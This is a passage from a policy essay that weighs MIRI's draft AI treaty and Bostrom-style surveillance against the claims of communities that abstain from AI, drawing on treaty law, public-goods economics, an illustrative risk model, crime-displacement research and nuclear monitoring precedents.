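Article XII of the draft lets any single party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, whether or not the target has joined the treaty. Force is meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. The attacking state must publish its reasons, may not annex territory, and must stop once the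 threat is over. The Council reviews the action only afterwards.

A non-party would have less protection against mistakes than a party. When one party raises a concern about another, the suspected state has five days to explain itself, and an inspection may clear it. It can also complain to the Council about an unjustified strike. The draft gives non-parties no such procedure, though the Council may ask them for information.

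Article II treats any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to create superintelligence, even in countries that never accepted the treaty. If a non-party used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model for translating its minority languages, the coalition would presume that it was trying to build something capable of destroying humanity.

A state that has really refused AI runs little risk of provoking a strike through its own conduct. It would be in more danger if a foreign group built a secret data centre on its territory, because Article XII also covers private actors and the strike would take place there.

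Joining would cost such a state little money, since the Council's members pay the budget. It would still have to pass laws, assign an agency to enforce the research ban, and admit inspectors at a day's notice.

Under Article XV, a state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to hand over its registered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain subject to Article XII afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. The rule is severe for a country with a large computing industry, but a state that abstains from AI would have nothing to hand over.

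### Would the agreement enable authoritarianism?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse centralised AI infrastructure and the powers to monitor training runs and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would prevent that and give societies time to prepare. They also note that governments already do similar things. The United States inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research, and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

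This answer is partly persuasive, but it depends on somebody building a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which the same researchers think is unlikely with present methods. If they are right, the alternative to the agreement is extinction rather than dictatorship, and the risk of extinction is their only argument for the agreement. Pointing to existing American surveillance is also an odd way to reassure people who fear authoritarianism, since many of them see that surveillance as part of the problem.

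The answer also offers less to people outside the coalition. They would have reason to fear two foreign powers that have promised in Article XII not to treat each other's justified strikes as provocations.

### What international law says about outsiders

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) states the old rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not joined it, unless that state consents. A treaty rule can later bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, but this normally requires most states to follow it out of a sense of legal duty, and a new agreement on AI would have no such history.

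Countries could carry out much of the draft without breaking this rule. They are generally free to refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, though the legality of breaking into foreign computers is disputed. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a danger that is still developing.

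Article XII of the draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Scher and colleagues list the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 among their precedents. Those strikes show that states are willing to act pre-emptively, but not that the law permits it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Parties to an AI agreement could promise not to call one another's strikes aggression, but they could not make that promise on behalf of a country that had not joined.

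Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles, as far as is necessary for international peace and security. This resembles MIRI's idea that some dangers are too serious for a state to escape the rules by staying out. But the Charter's principles are general, such as settling disputes peacefully, and don't include a limit on computing. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause binds non-members, because it places the duty on the UN. The clause now applies to hardly any states, because the UN has 193 members.

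UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can impose duties on a state that has rejected a treaty on the same subject. This does not break the rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because the obligation comes from the UN Charter, which the state did accept.

In April 2004 the Council used this power to pass Resolution 1540. It requires every state to refuse support to private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, enact laws against their activities, and control related materials at home and at its borders. These duties apply even to states that never joined the weapons treaties and to small island states with no nuclear industry. Some governments complained that a council of fifteen members had made law for every country.

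Resolution 1540 is a better precedent for a regime against AI misuse than for MIRI's agreement, because it is about private attackers. It is also much milder, since each state writes its own laws and the committee mostly collects reports and arranges assistance, with no power to inspect a country against its will. An abstaining state could probably comply with an AI version by passing a short statute and searching cargo. It is less certain that this would be enough protection, since some states took years to submit even a first report on the 2004 resolution.

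North Korea is the main precedent for binding a state that has left a treaty. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had served most of the notice period in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea return to the treaty, and ordered it to meet the obligations of a party to the treaty in the meantime.

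Leaving the treaty did not legally free North Korea from its rules, but the country kept its weapons and had tested five more devices by 2017. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for Article XV and admit that the consequences were not enough to stop the programme. They therefore want a state to give up its chips before it leaves. But a government determined to build superintelligence could ignore the notice period, and the coalition would again have to rely on sanctions or force.

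India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries have treated them more leniently. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Security Council urged them to join but did not order them to. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that jointly control nuclear exports, made an exception that let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear regime has survived these exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think an AI regime could not, because a single superintelligence built anywhere might be fatal.

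The rule that protects non-parties to a treaty covers only states, so it does not protect the Amish or the Sentinelese. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally binds a party across its whole territory. If the United States and India ratified the MIRI agreement, its prohibitions would therefore apply in Lancaster County and on North Sentinel Island without either community's consent. The Convention allows states to arrange otherwise. Denmark, for example, ratified the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without applying it to Greenland. Governments could write a similar exemption into an AI treaty if it were safe.

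A state could also accept inspections without joining. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip factories, which make most of the world's AI chips. An abstaining state could likewise stay outside the coalition and let inspectors confirm that it had no large clusters. The draft does not provide for this, but Article XII depends on credible evidence of dangerous activity, and such evidence would be less likely to emerge against a state that let inspectors in.

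### Politics in late 2026

By December 2026 there was no universal treaty on dangerous AI, and the main agreements were voluntary. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, in the Hindustan Times, noted that nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that they use the word "will" only for a promise to meet regularly.

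The Paris Call followed on 9 November, with commitments to share information and develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Its first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among them. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government among the signatories, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a requirement would give the Call some force over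 companies, but not over states.

Macron was addressing a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes Guterres asking member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for AI risk management within a year, backed by independent oversight. The UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records that in July he described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent".

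Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that Guterres's framework would include common tests, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but would not be a ban. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the summit did not set out to adopt a treaty or binding rules, and that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework should help each country build its own system for managing the risks. Many countries would start with very little. By the UN's figures, high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

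MIRI suggests that governments adopt its agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their borders. They would then notify each other of large training runs and negotiate limits that each could verify. Other countries would join later, and the coalition would try to persuade the holdouts. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist yet. At the September signing, Trump described superintelligence as a contest that would have "a winner and a loser" and said there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

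## Why one exempt territory can undo the protection

Bostrom's surveillance system and MIRI's treaty differ in most respects, but both are based on the belief that one place outside the rules could undo everyone else's effort. Whether that is true depends partly on how individual contributions combine to produce a shared result, which economists have studied since the 1980s, and partly on what attackers would do with a gap in the rules.

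### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists used to assume that the supply of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that it can depend on individual contributions in many other ways. Here xᵢ is member i's contribution, and X is the amount that everyone ends up with.

Cuts in carbon emissions follow the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A tonne saved counts the same in any country, and a country that does nothing withholds only its own share. A chain follows the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), because it breaks at its weakest link however strong the others are. The search for a vaccine follows the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), because once one laboratory has a working vaccine, everybody can use it and the failures elsewhere do not matter.

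Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to security, using the defence of a city as an example. The strength of a city wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

Protection is a weakest-link good when it depends on the member who contributes least, which gives a lot of influence to whoever finds contributing most burdensome. Varian shows that voluntary effort tends to settle at the level chosen by the member with the lowest benefit relative to burden, because nobody gains by doing more than that member. In a monitoring regime, that member might well be an Amish district, which would receive the same protection as everyone else but give up more of its way of life to get it. If the district did nothing, the others would bear the burden of monitoring and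 still be exposed. This helps explain why people who design universal regimes so often end up with compulsion. Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger membership is more likely to include somebody who finds contributing very burdensome.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful, because people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule when each person can see that the result depends on them. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. But it works best when everyone wants the same thing and would bear a similar burden to get it, and someone who has refused AI may deny that this is so.

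Many real cases fall between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a range of them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and weighting each one. Equal weights produce the sum rule, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest-link rule. Asking how much more the least-monitored place counts than the rest is therefore better than asking only whether protection against AI misuse is a weakest-link good.

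### Disease as the model case

The usual example of a weakest-link good is the eradication of a disease, and Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, gives the exact condition for it. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. When a fraction p of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − p)R₀, and the disease dies out once it drops below one. The critical level of immunisation is therefore

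p꜀ = 1 − 1/R₀.

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so its critical level is 83%. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2025) gives measles an R₀ of 12 to 18, so its critical level is between 92% and 94%. Health agencies aim for 95%.

Eradication means that the disease has gone from every country, so the lowest national level has to reach the critical level:

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p꜀.

A country that fails to eliminate a disease can reinfect countries that had eliminated it. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease then returned from South Africa.

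Barrett adds the qualification that if people mixed evenly across all borders, every country's immunisation level would in effect equal the global average, and only that average would matter. If the world had reached 95% immunisation and then exempted 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish in North America, the average would fall by less than 0.005 of a percentage point.

People do not mix evenly, so measles can spread through under-vaccinated communities even where average coverage is high, as it recently has in North America. Canada lost its official measles-free status in November 2025 after an outbreak of more than 5,000 cases, mostly in under-vaccinated communities in Ontario and Alberta. The Americas as a region lost its status at the same time, according to The New York Sun's *America at Risk of Losing Measles Elimination Status as Canada Fails* (2025). The United States followed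 a year later. Average vaccination coverage among its kindergarten children was 92.4%, not far below the target, but KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026) notes that coverage varied widely between states. A country loses its status if one strain spreads within it for a year, and the virologist Angela Rasmussen thought the data from Utah alone would have been enough to decide the US case, according to CNN's *US loses its measles elimination status after 26 years* (2026).

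One state could therefore end a country's elimination status, and one country could end a hemisphere's. But that status is a weakest-link good mainly because officials defined it as one. Losing it carries no direct penalties (International Business Times, *US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years*, 2026), and Canada's loss did not make a vaccinated child in Chile any less immune. Nearly all the Americans who fell ill in 2026 were unvaccinated or had no record of vaccination. The harm from measles was closer to a sum across communities, and those with low vaccination coverage bore most of it.

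An eradication programme can also sometimes succeed without vaccinating a small, isolated group. Barrett notes that measles persists only in populations of at least about half a million, because a smaller one has too few births to keep supplying the virus with people to infect. An isolated community of 400,000 might suffer a terrible outbreak, but the virus would then run out of hosts. Even so, smallpox vaccinators at times used force on people who refused.

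Many of the weak links in the smallpox campaign also had a problem that money could fix. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) explains that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, and that success depended on others helping them. Such help can't solve the problem when a community objects to the monitoring itself.

Someone planning an attack can look for the least monitored place and go there, so that place matters more the more freely people travel. This reverses Barrett's point about mixing. Infected travellers do not seek out the least vaccinated country, so more travel pulls every country towards the average.

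### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much difference movement makes. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose the world has eight billion people, and one in a million, Bostrom's suggested minimum, would destroy civilisation if they could. Suppose also that each of these 8,000 people has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year if unmonitored, and no chance if monitored. The regime then exempts one territory with 400,000 inhabitants.

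If λ is the expected number of successes, the probability of at least one is

1 − exp(−λ).

If would-be destroyers are spread evenly across the world, the exempt territory has 0.4 of them on average and about a two-in-three chance of having none. The expected number of successes is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 a year, so the annual risk is about 0.4%. Over fifty years, the expected number (λ) is 0.2 and the risk is about 18%.

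If 1% of the monitored destroyers, 80 people, move to the territory, the number of destroyers there rises to 80.4, λ rises to 0.804 and the annual risk is about 55%. If border checks stop nine in ten of the people trying to move, eight get through, λ is 0.084 and the annual risk is about 8%.

| Case | Expected successes a year | Risk in one year | Risk over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 80 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
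| Exemption, nobody moves | 0.004 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1% move, no border checks | 0.804 | 55% | Near certainty |
| 1% move, checks stop 90% | 0.084 | 8% | 98.5% |
| 1% move, checks stop 99% | 0.012 | 1.2% | 45% |

When nobody moves, the model follows the sum rule, under which each territory adds risk in proportion to its population. Exempting 40,000 people would be a tenth as dangerous as exempting 400,000, and exempting a hundred islanders would add a risk of one in a million a year. This proportion no longer holds when attackers move to the exempt territory, because 80 new arrivals pose about the same danger whether they settle among 400,000 people or 4,000. The belief that no exemption is small enough to be safe therefore depends almost entirely on attackers moving.

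How much an exemption matters also depends on how well the regime works everywhere else. Without any regime, the model's expected number of successes is 80 a year. Monitoring that missed just one in 20,000 of them would add 0.004 a year, as much as the exempt territory adds when nobody moves there. Monitoring that missed one in a hundred would add 0.8. An exemption that attracted nobody would then add very little to the total, and the authorities would do far more good by repairing their existing monitoring.

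Sotos (2017) used a similar model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation lasts if E independent actors each have a probability P of ending it in any given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P) raised to the power Ey, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. By this rule, the median survival time in the example would be 175 years if nobody moved, about eight years with 90% border checks, and about ten months with no checks.

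Both models treat the actors as independent. Real attackers may belong to one group, so 80 of them might make only a handful of separate attempts, though probably more capable ones. The models also assume a uniform success rate, which is doubtful. Sotos mentions the extreme case of someone who acquires a dangerous skill in order to end civilisation, and people who moved abroad to attack would be closer to that than the average person with a grudge. If each arrival had a 10% chance of success instead of 1%, border checks that stopped nine in ten would leave the annual risk at 55%.

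The number of capable people is just as uncertain. For biotechnology, Sotos counted at most about 180,000 people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If one in a million of them wanted to attack, the expected number of attackers would be 0.18. The example arrives at 8,000 destroyers by assuming that everyone who wants to attack is able to, which would be true only if AI or something else made expert skill unnecessary. The evidence on novices has not shown that yet.

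### Would one success be enough?

The formula gives the probability of at least one success, so it describes the danger to civilisation only if one success is enough to bring it down. Bostrom thinks some weapons would be that destructive, but he also considers weapons that would bring civilisation down only if used in several hundred cities.

This greatly changes the risk from a small exemption. If 80 attackers move to the exempt territory and nobody checks the border, the chance of at least one success in a year is 55%, but the chance of at least three is only 5%, and of ten or more about one in 67 million. Attacks from there could still cause horrifying losses under those conditions, but the world would have time to close the gap after the first.

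The harm also has to be able to leave the exempt territory. A contagious virus can leave with any traveller, but a bomb has to travel back through the monitored world to reach a large city. Pandemics therefore remain the best argument that no place can be exempt, at least until defences can contain an outbreak. The argument already looks weak for most cyberattacks. Shutting down one country's power grid would do terrible damage, but a catastrophe would probably require hackers to succeed in many places at once.

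### Would attackers move?

Displacement is the movement of a forbidden activity from a monitored place to an unmonitored one. Criminologists have studied it for decades because people raise it as an objection to almost every local measure. If the council lights one street, they argue, burglars will rob the next.

When crime becomes harder in one place, offenders mostly don't move elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting. They found displacement in 26% of their 574 observations, while in 27% crime also fell in places the measure did not cover. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction. Many of the underlying studies had weak designs, and the Center for Problem-Oriented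 Policing's *Appendix A*, which describes the data, recommends using the numbers only as a general guide, but later reviews with stricter methods reached similar conclusions.

Burglars tend to work in areas they know, and an unfamiliar district means more effort for an uncertain reward. When researchers asked burglars in the 1980s what they did if something stopped them, only 43% said they would look for another target.

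These findings offer little reassurance about a regime against catastrophe, mainly because such a regime can tolerate far less displacement. A scheme that prevents a hundred burglaries in one area is still a success if 25 of them move elsewhere. In the illustrative calculation, 1% of attackers moving is enough to ruin the protection, and hardly any study of burglary in a few neighbourhoods could detect an effect that small. The studies also looked mainly at nearby streets over short periods, whereas someone planning mass murder might cross an ocean and take years.

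Burglars and the apocalyptic residual also differ in motive. A burglar wants an easy gain and can pass up any particular one, but the price of a plane ticket would not stop anyone in the apocalyptic residual. In a version of Varian's model that includes an attacker, the outcome depends on who has more to gain relative to the cost of effort. If the defender does, he need only do enough to keep the attacker away, and the attacker gives up. If the attacker has more to gain, he keeps pushing, and the defender has to make the greatest effort he can. Most crime prevention benefits from attackers who give up, but a regime against the apocalyptic residual can't count on that.

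The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, shows how far such people may go. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes how three members flew to Perth in April 1993 and hired an estate agent to show them remote farms in Western Australia. They were evasive about what they needed, but said they wanted to do experiments that would benefit humankind. After an owner refused their offer of cash, the cult set up two front companies and used one to buy his sheep farm, about 375 miles from Perth, for roughly $400,000. Australian police later found traces of sarin in the soil.

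According to Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Aum ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group and kept going despite repeated failures. The case is weaker evidence for displacement than it first appears, because Australia was not exempt from anything and Aum seems to have wanted empty land and uranium more than lax policing. It also made the sarin for the subway attack in Japan rather than Australia. The case does show that a group of this kind will move abroad when it sees an advantage. It is unknown how many members of the apocalyptic residual would do the same, and the example's 1% could be far too high or too low.

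### Could they work there?

Al-Qaida tried to establish itself in Somalia in the early 1990s, expecting, as many people would, that the collapse of the Somali state would help it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, which is based on captured documents, judges the attempt largely a failure. Al-Qaida's men faced extortion, betrayal and local distrust, got caught up in clan conflicts they did not understand, and struggled to obtain supplies. The paper concludes that weakly governed areas such as coastal Kenya suited al-Qaida better than a failed state did.

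An exempt territory likewise has to offer an attacker more than an absence of monitoring. The attacker also needs somewhere to work, electricity, materials, and neighbours who will not ask questions. For Bostrom's team of five semi-skilled people, that could mean a year of deliveries and strangers coming and going. In a close-knit village, residents would notice five foreigners with a locked barn and talk about them.

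Attackers have to bring whatever an exempt territory lacks. North Sentinel Island has no electricity, shops or roads, and its inhabitants attack people who land, so building a laboratory there would be extremely hard. Amish settlements are much less isolated. Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has highways and courier services, and many of its residents are not Amish. Someone who rented a building there could order almost anything available in Philadelphia. An exemption covering the whole county would give attackers both privacy and supplies.

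Someone planning a cyberattack may not have to travel, since he can rent a server in another country. An exempt territory with fast connections and no inspections could attract that business, but a community that has refused AI is unlikely to have data centres to rent.

### Could anyone stop them at the border?

A system like the High-tech Panopticon would reveal who had bought a ticket to the exempt territory, what was in their luggage, and whom they had been talking to. It is therefore odd to argue against exemptions by assuming both that the regime can stop every attempt in the monitored world and that it cannot notice dangerous people leaving for the one place it does not watch.

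This objection is strong but incomplete. Bostrom's freedom tags detect suspicious acts, and a person who leaves before he has prepared anything may have committed none. Border officers can search for equipment more easily than for intentions, and such searches work if the territory has no equipment of its own. When members of the Aum cult brought chemicals into Australia in September 1993, some in containers marked as hand soap, customs officers found and seized them. The group then bought more in Australia. If replacements had not been available there, the seizure would have ended the project.

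In the example, officers checking newcomers would have to stop 199 of every 200 attackers to bring the danger from newcomers down to the danger from the territory's own residents. A busy airport could not meet that standard, but a place that receives a few dozen visitors a year might come closer, and India already forbids people to approach North Sentinel Island. An exemption could also apply to named residents instead of the land, so that newcomers would still be monitored.

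Even if nobody could cross the border, residents of the exempt territory could still cause a catastrophe. If the world accepted a 1% chance of this over fifty years, the example's figures would limit the exempt population to about 20,000. That limit would cover the Sentinelese but not the Amish. The calculation assumes that would-be destroyers are as common in these communities as elsewhere and have the same 1% chance of success. Both assumptions are probably too pessimistic for pacifist farmers without laboratories.

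### When any exemption is fatal

The conditions fit into one expression. Let n be the number of would-be destroyers already living in the exempt territory, m the number who try to move there, b the share of those whom border checks stop, s each one's annual chance of success with the means available there, and T the number of years for which the regime has to last. The exemption then adds a risk of

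1 − exp(−s[n + m(1 − b)]T).

"Any exemption is fatal" means that this risk is large for every territory, however small. As the population shrinks, n falls towards zero, and the remaining risk comes almost entirely from newcomers, s × m(1 − b). The claim holds only if one successful attack is enough and its effects can spread beyond the territory. It also requires that a meaningful number of attackers would move there, that they could bring what they need or get it there, and that nobody could reliably keep them out. Finally, the rest of the world must be so well protected that the exemption is the main remaining danger. If any of these conditions fails, some exemption is small enough to tolerate.

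In Bostrom's example, a state with good laboratories and international airports refuses surveillance on principle. If engineered pandemics became easy to start and impossible to contain, exempting that state would defeat the regime, even if other states had nearly perfect monitoring. Exempting the Sentinelese would not, because attackers could not easily reach their island and would not have the means to work there. The Amish are a harder case. Their own numbers and habits add little danger, but they live on open roads among people who can buy laboratory equipment, and no border separates them from anyone else.

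## What an abstaining community could still be spared

The calculations for exempt territories were based on an exemption that ends all monitoring of residents, but a regime could grant a much narrower one. Between them, MIRI's draft treaty and Bostrom's Panopticon impose six kinds of burden, which vary greatly in how heavy they are and how much protection they provide.

| Part of the regime | Security lost if abstainers escape it | Burden on abstainers if they don't |
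|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on dangerous AI development and on weapons | Large: an attacker could work there legally, and local police would have no grounds to stop him | Very small for people who do without AI anyway |
| Duty to declare equipment and admit inspectors | Large where there are laboratories or AI chips, close to nothing where there are neither | Paperwork and visits by strangers, who could bring a deadly infection to an isolated people |
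| Observation from outside | Large: nobody would notice new buildings, power lines or cargo | Small for distant sensors, heavier for low-flying drones or intercepted messages |
| Observation of persons | Small where nobody has dangerous equipment; elsewhere large, since little else would reveal a few people working indoors | Severe: constant surveillance, even at home and at worship |
| Enforcement agents in the territory | A slower response, which matters most if an attacker could finish within days | Armed outsiders, or machines, among people who wanted neither |
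| Cost | None, provided that somebody else pays | Taxes and equipment to contain a technology they refused |

The heaviest burdens do not always provide the most protection. Constant observation is the hardest to live with, but it adds little where nobody has the means to do harm. The prohibition hardly burdens a community without AI, and waiving it would be reckless. The financial cost is the easiest burden to waive. At Bostrom's hypothetical $140 a head, monitoring 400,000 Amish would cost $56 million a year, which is less than a cent per person if the rest of the world paid it.

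### Observation from outside

The best working example of observation from outside is the International Monitoring System, a network of sensors built to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all such explosions, but it is not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States and China signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

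The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built the network anyway. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, with 16 laboratories to support them. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also measure radioactive gases, which can seep out of a sealed underground test.

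All of these signals cross borders. When North Korea tested its first device on 9 October 2006, more than twenty seismic stations recorded it, one as far away as South America, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. Member states had a first automatic estimate of the time, place and size in under two hours. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada measured raised levels of xenon-133, a radioactive gas, and analysts found that the winds could have carried it from the test site. The gas shows that an explosion was nuclear. According to the CTBTO, stations in Japan and Russia supplied this evidence after the 2013 test.

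Nobody had to enter North Korea to learn this, and no North Korean had to fill in a form or wear a device. The instruments measure ground motion and airborne gas, not what a villager near the test site says or believes. Most of the stations are in other countries, whose governments agreed to host them. Even a state at odds with the treaty may keep its stations running. Russia still operates its 32 facilities and sends the data to Vienna, as the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

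The network works so well partly because a nuclear explosion is enormous and little in ordinary life resembles it. A large data centre is also conspicuous, since it uses as much electricity as a town and satellites can see its cooling equipment. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, and a biology laboratory in a barn may show no sign of its purpose from outside. Distant sensors would therefore find a large hidden data centre much more reliably than a hidden virus. An intelligence agency could look for the virus by reading people's messages, but even from abroad that would be observation of persons.

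Outside observation can also leave a suspicion unresolved. CTBTO (2026) puts the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, some 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes a Norwegian seismologist, Ben Dando, who thought the wave pattern fitted an explosion but the signal was too weak to confirm or rule out a test. China denies the accusation. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

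### Leaving people alone on conditions

A conditional exemption would leave a community alone as long as the evidence shows that it lacks the means to cause a catastrophe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a similar arrangement since 1974. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the reporting and inspection that other states accept, although the state is still banned from making nuclear weapons.

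The first version had a serious flaw, as *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains. It suspended both the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency could not check that the state qualified. In effect, the agency granted the exemption unless it had heard that the state did not qualify.

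In 2005 the agency's board decided that this was a weakness. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the revised protocol, which restores the initial report and allows inspections. Under the protocol, a state loses the exemption if it holds more than a fixed quantity of nuclear material, such as a kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, or if it decides to build a nuclear facility. It has to notify the agency as soon as it makes that decision, long before there is anything to inspect.

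By June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency says it can no longer reach any yearly conclusion about those 13. Nobody is accusing them of building bombs, but the agency has no evidence of its own either way, and after twenty years it has stopped giving them the benefit of the doubt.

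Saudi Arabia shows the exemption ending as intended. Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* notes that the country was the last to sign the original version of the protocol. Running a reactor would have obliged it to give the protocol up. It asked to do so in July 2024, before starting its first reactor, according to VOA, and the protocol had ended by the following summer. But the Saudi government volunteered to give up the exemption, which a government with something to hide would not do.

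A regime against AI misuse could copy the triggers. A community would lose its exemption if it acquired, or decided to acquire, AI chips or laboratory equipment above a stated threshold, sheltered outsiders who had such equipment, or refused a check after someone produced specific evidence. Unpopular beliefs and rumours would not be grounds for ending the exemption.

The dispute over China's alleged test suggests that an ambiguous signal should not be enough to end an exemption. If it were, any powerful accuser could end one at will. A safer rule would let suspicion trigger only a check of the point in doubt, and would restore the exemption if inspectors found nothing.

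### Proving a negative

Abstention itself needs verifying, so a community that wants to keep inspectors out may have to let them in to show that it has nothing to inspect. Nuclear inspection avoids much of this difficulty because uranium and plutonium are rare and few places process them. Laboratory equipment is far more common, and an inspector cannot see what people know.

Evidence from elsewhere can do some of the work. Suppliers know where they have delivered DNA synthesisers, and satellite pictures show whether a valley has power lines. How much more the regime needs depends on how quickly the community could become dangerous. Suppose it would take a time A to get from what it has now to a working weapon, that checks happen at intervals of C, and that the authorities need a time R to intervene. Since an attacker could start the day after a check, occasional checks can replace constant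 monitoring only if

C + R < A.

A yearly visit is enough if A is three years and R is a month, but useless if A is a week. The IAEA similarly estimates how long a state would need to complete each path to a bomb, sorts the paths into two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more, and checks the short ones more often. Nobody has comparable estimates for engineered viruses. Better AI models would presumably shorten A even for a community that never used them, because an attacker could bring in advice he got from them.

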